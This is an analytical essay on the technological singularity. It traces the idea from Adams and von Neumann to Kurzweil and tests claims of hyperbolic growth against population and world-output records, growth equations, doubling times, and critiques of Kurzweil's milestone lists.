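# The technological singularity: the evidence for and against it, and the part played by promotion

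## What a technological singularity is and what would count as evidence for it

A technological singularity is a proposed point in history at which technological progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Most versions involve artificial intelligence (AI). Machines that outdo people at research would build better machines, which would then build even better ones. In a stricter, mathematical sense, the word means a date at which some growing quantity, such as the world's population or the ability of AI systems, would become infinite if it kept following the same curve. For decades, the idea was discussed mainly by mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both said that the singularity had arrived. Whether any evidence could support their claim depends on which definition they meant.

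### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea back to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a long obituary, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living in the ways they were used to. That sentence is the only record of the conversation. Ulam gave no date, rate or mechanism, and did not say which of them chose the word.

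The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

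In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) made greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity. He remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge saw four routes to the singularity: computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. If it never came, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, leaving very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up".

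The date most people now associate with the singularity is 2045, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil set in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and repeated in 2024. Kurzweil reasons from charts of technological performance. He argues that each technology levels off but a successor takes over, so overall performance keeps growing exponentially until human and machine intelligence merge. His 2045 is therefore a milestone on an exponential curve, at which performance is still finite.

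### Nine meanings of one word

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of the term in use.

| Meaning | What it asserts | Proponents named by Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
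| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of further technology | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Superintelligence | Something smarter than people comes into being | The Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee what comes next | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
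| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment when it starts to slow | Theodore Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite within a finite time | Few, if any |

Some of these claims contradict each other. On the inflexion-point reading, acceleration ends at the singularity, while on Kurzweil's reading it continues. Other claims are independent of each other. Superintelligence could arrive without acceleration. Sandberg sketches a case in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from far below and eventually passes it. A prediction horizon does not even require growth. Sandberg cites a model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand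 repeatedly set a price. For some settings the price moves chaotically, so small errors about today's market grow until any forecast is worthless.

Evidence for a singularity in one sense therefore does not carry over to the others. A chart of rising computer speed is relevant to accelerating change but hardly relevant to whether people can foresee the future. Sandberg doubts that historical growth data can support or refute an intelligence explosion, because fitting a curve to the past assumes that the singularity will grow out of a process already under way, and Good's loop might not have started yet.

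### Three claims about growth

Claims about growth come in three strengths. The weakest is exponential growth, in which the percentage rate is constant, so every doubling takes the same time. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so the doublings get shorter. The strongest claim is a finite-time singularity, in which the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many occur before a fixed date.

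One equation covers all three, and the philosopher Toby Ord takes it as his starting point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, follows economists in writing

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the quantity that grows, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and p, the feedback exponent, is a measure of how strongly the present level of A drives its further growth. (Ord's own letter for the exponent is r, and Sandberg's is φ.) Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). If p is 1, that rate never changes. If p is 2, it doubles whenever A doubles. Starting from a level A₀ at time zero, the solutions are:

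- **p below 1:** A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p)). Growth is slower than exponential and each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 0 the curve is a straight line, and with p = ½ it is quadratic.
- **p equal to 1:** A(t) = A₀e^(kt). Growth is exponential, every doubling takes (ln 2)/k, and A is finite at every date.
- **p above 1:** A(t) = A₀/(1 − t/T)^(1/(p−1)). Growth is hyperbolic, which means super-exponential along a curve that becomes infinite at the finite date T.

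The date is T = 1/((p−1)kA₀^(p−1)), a formula that *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives in slightly different notation. It is easier to picture as the sum of all the doubling times. When p is above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If the first takes D years, the doubling times form a geometric series that adds up to D/(1 − 2^(1−p)) years.

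If every doubling takes two years, growth is exponential and can go on indefinitely. If instead p = 2 and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after it half a year, then a quarter, and so on. The doubling times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so the curve, A(t) = 4A₀/(4 − t), rises without limit as t approaches four.

| Growth since the start | Exponential, every doubling two years | Hyperbolic, p = 2 |
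|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4-fold | 4 years | 3 years |
| 8-fold | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 16-fold | 8 years | 3.75 years |
| 1,024-fold | 20 years | 34 hours short of 4 years |
| About a million-fold | 40 years | 2 minutes short of 4 years |

Ord takes the same numbers from a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, computing speed doubles in two years. The researchers who produce the next doubling are programs running on those faster computers, so they need only one year.

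The date T is sensitive to details that a headline would leave out. With p = 1.1 in place of 2, each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last, and a curve with the same two-year start becomes infinite after about thirty years. The phrase "doubling time" is also ambiguous, because an accelerating curve grows more slowly at the start than it does on average over the first doubling. Li and colleagues calculate the difference for p = 1.39, a value they use only as an illustration. The curve becomes infinite after 16.65 months if 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the start, and after 19 months if the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months.

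### Why an exponential curve is not evidence of a singularity

An exponential curve grows at the same percentage rate everywhere, so no date on it is special. The "knee" where it seems to turn sharply upwards on an ordinary scale is an effect of the axes. Extending the chart by ten doublings moves the knee ten doublings to the right.

One would also expect exponential growth under quite different futures. The growth may continue, or it may be the lower part of an S-curve, as Ord notes. The equation dA/dt = kA − kA²/K is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth while A is far below K, but A eventually levels off at K. A steady exponential record is about equally probable whether a plateau or an intelligence explosion lies ahead, so its likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false) is close to 1.

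A long record of exponential growth is evidence against the claim that a quantity is already growing hyperbolically. With p = 2, the doubling time would halve at every doubling, which would soon be obvious. Defenders of an intelligence explosion can still reply that the feedback has not begun, but then their case has to rest on the mechanism rather than the growth record.

### How modellers read the infinity

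Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects the infinite value to occur. Sandberg could name only one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory concerns the last moments of a collapsing universe. Ord is not sure anybody in the field believes it. He quotes a 2003 exchange between Kurzweil, Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec in which even Kurzweil found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come out of a finite world.

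Some economists have treated the infinity as a reason to reject the equation. Sandberg recounts an argument by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen that, in any plausible history, knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and never starts from zero at a finite date in the past. Exponents above 1 break the first condition and exponents below 1 break the second, which leaves only p = 1. Sandberg objects that they require a very abstract model to hold for all time. The objection seems right, and exponential growth could not meet that requirement either. Growth that consumes physical resources must eventually slow down, because even an expansion at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time.

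The more common reading comes from physics, where an infinity in a theory of gravity marks where the theory stops applying. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) shows this kind of breakdown with a population y whose productivity per head rises with its size by a factor e^(Ky). While Ky is small, 1 + Ky approximates that factor well, and using the approximation produces a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. Close to that date, however, y is so large that Ky is no longer small, so the approximation fails before the hyperbola reaches infinity.

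On this reading, the model must stop holding before T because something left out of the equation, perhaps a shortage of resources or a minimum time for each round of research, will limit growth. Li and colleagues show that the infinity disappears if the growth rate saturates. Growth could still be very large before the model fails. In the worked example, a hyperbola that broke down a week before T would already have carried A to about 200 times its starting level, while the exponential would have reached only four times that level. Ord makes the general point that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still fit over an enormous range of capability.

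### The doubling-time test

A claim of accelerating growth can be tested without assuming that growth becomes infinite, by checking whether the doubling time shrinks, how long it keeps shrinking, and whether the quantity being measured matters.

The useful measurement is how long each successive doubling takes, since large numbers and steep charts are compatible with any of the three claims. Constant doubling times mean exponential growth, and shrinking ones mean super-exponential growth. Shrinking doubling times alone do not establish a finite-time singularity. If successive doublings take 2, 1, ⅔, ½ and ⅖ years, and so on, the times shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit, so the curve never becomes infinite. Ord gives such growth, which has no vertical asymptote, a much larger place than earlier modellers did. A hyperbola requires each doubling time to be shorter than the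 last by a constant factor.

The weaker the shrinkage in doubling time, the longer it has to last before an observer can detect it. In the worked example, the hyperbola and the exponential stay within 6% of each other for the first two years, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. A year later the hyperbola is at 4 and the exponential at 2.8. With p = 1.1, the doubling time takes ten doublings to fall by half. Li and colleagues studied an idealised version of the problem, in which the observer knows the starting rate and only has to decide whether new ideas arrive at a constant or a rising rate. They found that the number of ideas needed grows as the inverse of the acceleration to the power of two-thirds, so an acceleration one-eighth as strong takes about four times as many observations. Real data are messier, and one short doubling proves little, because growth may have stepped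 up from one steady rate to another.

The hardest problem is choosing which quantity to measure. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) plots computer chess since the 1980s in Elo points, the usual rating of playing strength. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to win 64% of the time. Ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially, which the post treats as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Ord replies that Elo is a logarithmic scale, and that the same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, and no fact about chess determines which scale is the natural one.

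The post is still right that inputs are poor evidence of outputs, and a doubling time is most informative when its units mean something apart from the chart, as people and hours of work do. Taking logarithms can turn super-exponential growth into something slower, but it cannot remove a finite-time singularity, because if A becomes infinite then so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale can remove one. Ord's example is the average time that a system works before it makes a mistake. That time becomes infinite when the system's reliability reaches 100%, though the only change is that the system no longer fails at one kind of task.

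## World population and economic output over thousands of years

World population has a natural unit, the person, and estimates of it go back further than almost any other record of human progress. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to these estimates and published a prediction that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

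### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after dropping figures that looked like copies of one another. They used least squares to fit the curve

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where N is population, t is the year and t₀ is the date of infinity. They obtained t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, and the curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The feedback exponent p, which here equals 1 + 1/k, is about 2, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

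The prediction had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. It was a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

Von Foerster and colleagues had a serious argument for why population growth could speed up as numbers rose. Biologists usually expect crowding to slow growth, because animals compete for food and space. The paper argued that people can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature, and that a larger coalition might play better. It also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the same trend. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The curve is less accurate when extended backwards, as it puts the first human being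 about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The table compares the equation's values with population figures up to 1990 from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) and with recent estimates.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 27 | about 8 |
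| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For about thirty years the actual population was larger than the equation predicted. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) recounts that the equation came closer than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s. Population fell below the predicted level only around 1993, but its growth rate had fallen short earlier. By the mid-1980s the equation required growth of about 2.4% a year, while Kremer's figures give 1.8%. The actual rate had peaked in the 1960s, at between 2.1% and 2.3%.

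Falling fertility broke the loop. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and colleagues had predicted an infinite population only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years, and they recommended a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would roughly halve the birth rate. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, but they had expected lower fertility to require a deliberate and extraordinarily difficult effort. Their equation did not allow for parents choosing smaller families as they grew richer.

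### More people, more ideas

Economists later made the coalition argument more precise. Kremer combined two old ideas. Thomas Malthus argued that better technology feeds more people, and that population grows until income per head is back at subsistence. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that more people means more potential inventors.

Let output be Y = AN^α, where A is the level of technology, N is population, the amount of land is fixed, and α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per head is then AN^(α−1). If population always adjusts until that income equals a subsistence level ȳ, then

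N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

and every improvement in technology supports a larger population. Kremer then supposes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An idea costs the same to invent whether ten people use it or ten million, so the growth rate of technology is gN, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two together gives

(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1−α)

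This is the doomsday equation with p = 2, now derived from assumptions that one can test separately.

The infinity depends on the exact form of those assumptions. Kremer adapted a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, who had described much the same feedback in 1988 using equations in logarithms. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Lee's version can accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any date.

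### Kremer's data and his natural experiment

Kremer's population series runs from 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. For each of 37 periods, he compared the growth rate with the population at the start. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That share fell to 62% when he gave longer periods more weight. When he estimated the exponent p from the data, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960.

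A rising population and a rising growth rate could have another common cause, so Kremer also looked at regions where the feedback between population and technology had run separately. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps raised sea levels and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones should have had more inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster.

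By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, the same order as their land areas. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order at random.

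This is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and comparing only four regions cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of population. Population density fits the theory less well than technology does. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre and the Americas 0.36, but by Kremer's estimates Tasmania, at 0.018 to 0.074, may have been more densely populated than mainland Australia, at 0.026.

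His simple model also fails after 1960, as he recognised. He therefore made population respond with a delay, which lets income rise slowly above subsistence, and assumed that people have fewer children at high incomes. The extended model produces a long acceleration followed by a slowdown, so it fits the record better and no longer predicts a singularity in population.

### From population to world output

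Once people stop having more children as their incomes rise, population is a poor measure of how much an economy can produce. Later work therefore used world output, the value of everything people produce in a year. DeLong (1998) made long series of world output available by combining Kremer's population figures with estimates of income per head.

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) fitted hyperbolas to both population and DeLong's output series, and put the singularity at around 2052. They expected a change of regime then, comparable to a phase transition such as water freezing, rather than infinite output. The forecast is hard to test because a collapse, a lasting slowdown or an explosion would each confirm it. Roodman complains that such fits typically come with vague methods and no standard errors.

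The economist Robin Hanson doubted that world output had followed a single curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he modelled 54 estimates of output over two million years as a series of exponential phases. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, but the whole economy was still doubling only about every 15 years because the transition to industry was incomplete.

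Hanson's curves, which model growth as a series of exponential phases, missed the data by 1.7% to 1.8% on average. The best single hyperbola missed by 10% and became infinite in 2004. The comparison favors Hanson's models because they have eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has three. Even so, his result shows that growth can speed up enormously over two million years without following a hyperbola.

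Hanson also estimated that if a further phase sped growth up by as much as earlier transitions had, the economy would double every one to three weeks, and that the change could come within a century. This forecast relies on a very small sample of two or three past transitions. His other model, a sum of four exponentials, gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. Roodman notes that an endless series of ever-faster phases would also produce a singularity, so the two pictures of history differ more about the past than about the distant future.

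### Roodman's random histories

Earlier authors had mostly drawn a smooth curve and treated the distance of each data point from it as error. In reality a plague or an early invention changes everything that follows. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, borrowed methods from the pricing of financial options to build this into the model. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = sy^B + δ + random shock

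where y is world output, s sets the pace, δ allows for steady depreciation or appreciation, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. In the notation used here, p = 1 + B.

He fitted the equation to world output from 10,000 BC, when it was about $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. The starting figure is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. He found B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so p is about 1.55 and acceleration is weaker than in Kremer's population data. In the fitted model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

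That last number assumes the model is correct, so it should not persuade anyone who doubts the model. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the explosion avoidable, but it did not. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a less technical account, explains that the range around 2047 does not account for uncertainty about whether the equation has the right form.

His own checks support such doubt. Actual history lies mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories, but he had tuned the simulations to that same history. In a harder test, he fitted the model only to data before a given date and then predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and the four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. The nineteenth century looks like a break with the past, and recent growth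 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

By a rough calculation, a smooth curve with B = 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year.

Roodman still takes the infinity seriously as a sign of instability, because standard economics produces it so easily. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four over a generation, output quadruples, because twice the labour, capital and skills are used twice as well. If the economy invests the same share of that larger output over the next generation, each input rises from 2 to 6 and output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36.

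Textbook models do not produce this acceleration because technology and labour grow at rates fixed outside the model, so they assume steady growth instead of explaining it. But when Roodman added natural resources that the economy depletes, simulated output collapsed instead of growing explosively.

### How much of the record is guesswork

All these fits depend on numbers for periods when almost nobody counted people. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplies most of the ancient population figures, jokingly admitted that they had sometimes "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

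Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. The other series provide little independent support. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economist Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the centuries before 1500, and DeLong started from Kremer's population data. Estimates of world output before 1800 are largely population estimates multiplied by an income close to subsistence. The fitted dates, from 2004 to about 2052, therefore come from overlapping data and differ mostly because of the methods chosen.

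Kremer had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that random errors should work against his result, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast, and small populations then seem to grow quickly. He also saw no sign that McEvedy and Jones had assumed a hyperbola. If they filled gaps by assuming constant percentage growth, that would also have masked any acceleration. These are fair points about random error and one kind of bias, but they don't make guessed population figures more reliable.

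Garfinkel also asked whether the figures, taken at face value, favour a hyperbola before the industrial era. Using population data up to 1700, he estimated the exponent relating the growth rate to population and found it was between about −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of zero would mean exponential growth, and Kremer's simple model requires an exponent of 1. Garfinkel concluded that a single transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution is at least as consistent with the evidence as hyperbolic growth over ten thousand years.

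The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended gradual acceleration in a reply to the post. He argued that a model with several separate phases has more adjustable parts, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. He also pointed out that growth since 1500, where the data are best, has sped up over several centuries instead of jumping once. Garfinkel answered that maize and potatoes from the Americas probably gave population growth an unusual boost in those centuries, and that a transition could take several hundred years.

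Christiano accepted that the case for accelerating growth between the agricultural and industrial revolutions was weak, because it depends heavily on the estimated population in AD 1. By his arithmetic, if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. Kremer's figures show a rise of only about 40 times, so growth must have accelerated if the fivefold estimate is right. But if the population in AD 1 was higher than usually estimated and only doubled by 1500, the same pace would imply about a hundredfold rise over the earlier period, which the uncertain estimates could allow.

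There is therefore good evidence that growth sped up over the last few centuries, but not that it followed a single curve going back to the Stone Age.

### The slowdown since about 1960

The record since 1960 is much better, and the doubling-time test can be applied to it. Working back from 8.2 billion people in 2024 through Kremer's figures gives the following doublings.

| Population (billions) | Approximate dates | Years to double |
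|---|---|---|
| 0.13 to 0.26 | 320 BC to AD 960 | 1,280 |
| 0.26 to 0.51 | 960 to 1575 | 610 |
| 0.51 to 1.03 | 1575 to 1823 | 250 |
| 1.03 to 2.05 | 1823 to 1933 | 110 |
| 2.05 to 4.1 | 1933 to 1976 | 43 |
| 4.1 to 8.2 | 1976 to 2024 | 48 |

If the early figures are right, each doubling of world population up to 1976 took half as long as the one before, or less, as a hyperbola with p = 2 requires. The next doubling should have taken just over 20 years, but it took longer than the one before. World output has also stopped accelerating. Hanson put its doubling time at about 15 years around 2000, and Roodman's figures give 19 years for the doubling that followed. In the United States, which has long been close to the forefront of technology, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

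Sixty years is short compared with ten thousand, and Roodman argues that the slowdown could be a pause. But sixty years is a long time for a hyperbolic curve this close to its singularity. When von Foerster and colleagues wrote, their singularity was only 66 years away, and their curve implied that population would double infinitely many times before then, but it has not yet doubled twice.

Sandberg reports a more hopeful reading of the fall in fertility by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who argues that people have switched from having many children to investing more in each one. Better-educated people might then contribute more to technology and make up for their smaller numbers. If so, the loop would still work through knowledge, but growth in output per person should eventually speed up, and it has not done so in the United States.

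### Whether AI could restore the loop

In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) draws a different argument from the slowdown. Growing wealth had once led to more people, who produced more ideas, but this loop broke when wealth stopped increasing the population. Alexander suggests that AI might restart it by turning money directly into researchers. Li and colleagues, writing a month before the doomsday date, observed that hyperbolic growth had returned as a hypothesis about software.

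The economics behind this is fairly conventional. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson, new ideas become harder to find in the most plausible growth models, so steady growth needs a steadily growing population. These models are consistent with the fact that growth has not sped up since 1880. They can also produce super-exponential growth if extra output leads to extra people. An AI system that could replace a researcher would count as a person in these models, and a company could add more such systems by buying more computers.

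Sandberg describes a version in which the human population never changes. Leaving out constant shares, knowledge A grows according to

dA/dt = BK^β L^γ A^θ

where K is capital, L is the fixed labour force, B is now just a positive constant, and the exponents measure how much each input contributes to research. Capital grows because people reinvest part of output. If θ + β is above 1, the system reaches a finite-time singularity without one additional person. Economies have had growing capital and knowledge for two centuries without such an outcome, which suggests that θ + β has been below 1 while machines only assisted human researchers. The argument for AI is that β would rise sharply once machines could do the research themselves.

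Critics reply that small changes in the assumptions would overturn such results. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that when output depends only on inputs that people can accumulate, whether growth becomes explosive depends on whether one exponent is slightly below or slightly above 1. Roodman's calculations suggest a wider margin in at least one case. In his example economy, growth remains explosive unless the parameter for how past discoveries affect new ones is below −9, and estimates from American data for 1930 to 2015 put it at about −3. But his example assumes that every input, including the supply of labour, grows with output, a condition that stopped holding for human labour and that AI would have to restore.

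The historical data can lend some support to one part of this argument. If Kremer is right, adding minds sped up the growth of technology when ideas could spread, and nothing in his model requires those minds to be human. The data cannot show whether AI systems are good enough substitutes for researchers, because no earlier machine could do a researcher's job. They also cannot date a singularity driven by AI, because Roodman's estimate of 2047 depends on the pace of human births, schooling and the spread of ideas between people. A feedback loop that ran through data centres would have a different pace and different bottlenecks.

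Someone who thinks the acceleration was real should therefore consider a restarted loop modestly more likely than someone who accepts Garfinkel's single transition. Christiano, who leans towards the first view, said that historical extrapolation left him at "maybe, maybe not" on whether rapid acceleration was coming soon. For a more definite answer, he looked at current developments in technology.

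## Lists of inventions and performance curves of single technologies

Population and output measure technology only indirectly. Ray Kurzweil's case for a singularity uses more direct records: lists of turning points from the Big Bang to the internet, and charts of how much computation a fixed sum buys.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to create the next. He reasoned that better tools help people make better tools, so progress speeds up exponentially, and that success attracts money, which adds a further layer of exponential growth.

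Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. Doubling every decade gives only about 14,800 such years, but his figure is higher because he expects the doublings themselves to get faster. Nobody knows how to measure a "year of progress", so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and no observation would reveal it.

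### Computation per dollar

His data on computers are much better. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that an inflation-adjusted $1,000 would buy. The machines used five successive kinds of hardware: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits.

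On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth would have given a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He fitted the curve

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

which implies a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and about eight months in 2050. This is a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It is super-exponential, but it never reaches infinity.

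Kurzweil's explanation starts with computing power V that is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, then dW/dt = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth with p = 1. To get acceleration, he adds spending on computers that grows exponentially at its own rate g:

dW/dt = ce^(gt)W, so W = W₀ exp[(c/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

The acceleration in this model comes entirely from the growth in spending. If spending levelled off, computing power would still grow, but at a constant percentage rate. The model therefore gives no reason to expect acceleration from computers helping to design computers, unless that feedback is stronger than Kurzweil assumed.

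### How a list of milestones becomes a straight line

Kurzweil plotted milestones in the history of life and technology on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The points fall close to a straight line, with far less time between recent events than between ancient ones.

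The same line can appear without any acceleration. Suppose that one important event happens every year, but the person compiling the list remembers fewer of the older ones, and includes one in ten of the events from ten years ago, one in a hundred from a century ago and one in a thousand from a millennium ago. The period from 100 to 1,000 years ago is ten times as long as the period from 10 to 100 years ago, so it contains ten times as many events, but the compiler includes only a tenth as large a share of them. The list therefore has about the same number of events, a little over two, for every factor of ten in age.

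A list of this kind might have events 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so each gap is 90% of the age of the event that begins it. Since log(gap) = log(age) + log(0.9), plotting the logarithm of the gap against the logarithm of the age gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Including more events for each factor of ten lowers the line but does not change its slope.

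The real list is very similar to this one. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics, compiled it. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how he collected 302 events, grouped those that fell close together, and averaged the dates in each group to get 28 milestones. Some of them appear below.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Gap as share of age |
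|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First flowering plants | 130 million | 75 million | 58% |
| Modern humans | 106,000 | 70,200 | 66% |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Radio, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |

From 100 years ago back to 10 billion years ago, the number of milestones in each factor of ten is 3, 3, 3, 4, 2, 3, 3 and 3. This regularity is probably due in part to the grouping, because Modis sorted the events into time bins that get wider further back in time. The fall of Rome, the invention of zero and the Muslim conquests count as one milestone although they span well over a century, while the early and middle twentieth century count as two.

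When the gaps between listed events are plotted against the events' age, a straight line is about as likely to appear if the distant past is merely seen in less detail as it is if history has accelerated. The line also places the singularity at whatever date the compiler calls the present, because the gaps shrink to zero at an age of zero. If the trend were a real hyperbola, the projected year would stay the same no matter when the plot was made.

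Modis raised this possibility himself, as devil's advocate, writing that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". An acquaintance had told him to add Facebook, which she considered as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed.

### Whether fifteen lists are better than one

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answers the charge of selection by saying that fifteen independent lists show the same trend, which would therefore be unlikely to come from one author's tastes. Modis (2006) replied in *The Singularity Myth* that all the lists came from two of Modis's own articles and that several were not independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer had supplied one without dates, so Modis added them. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and both of these lists drew heavily on the other twelve. One source was a class assignment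 that a biology professor had posted online. Only Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" covered the whole period with dates. The fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

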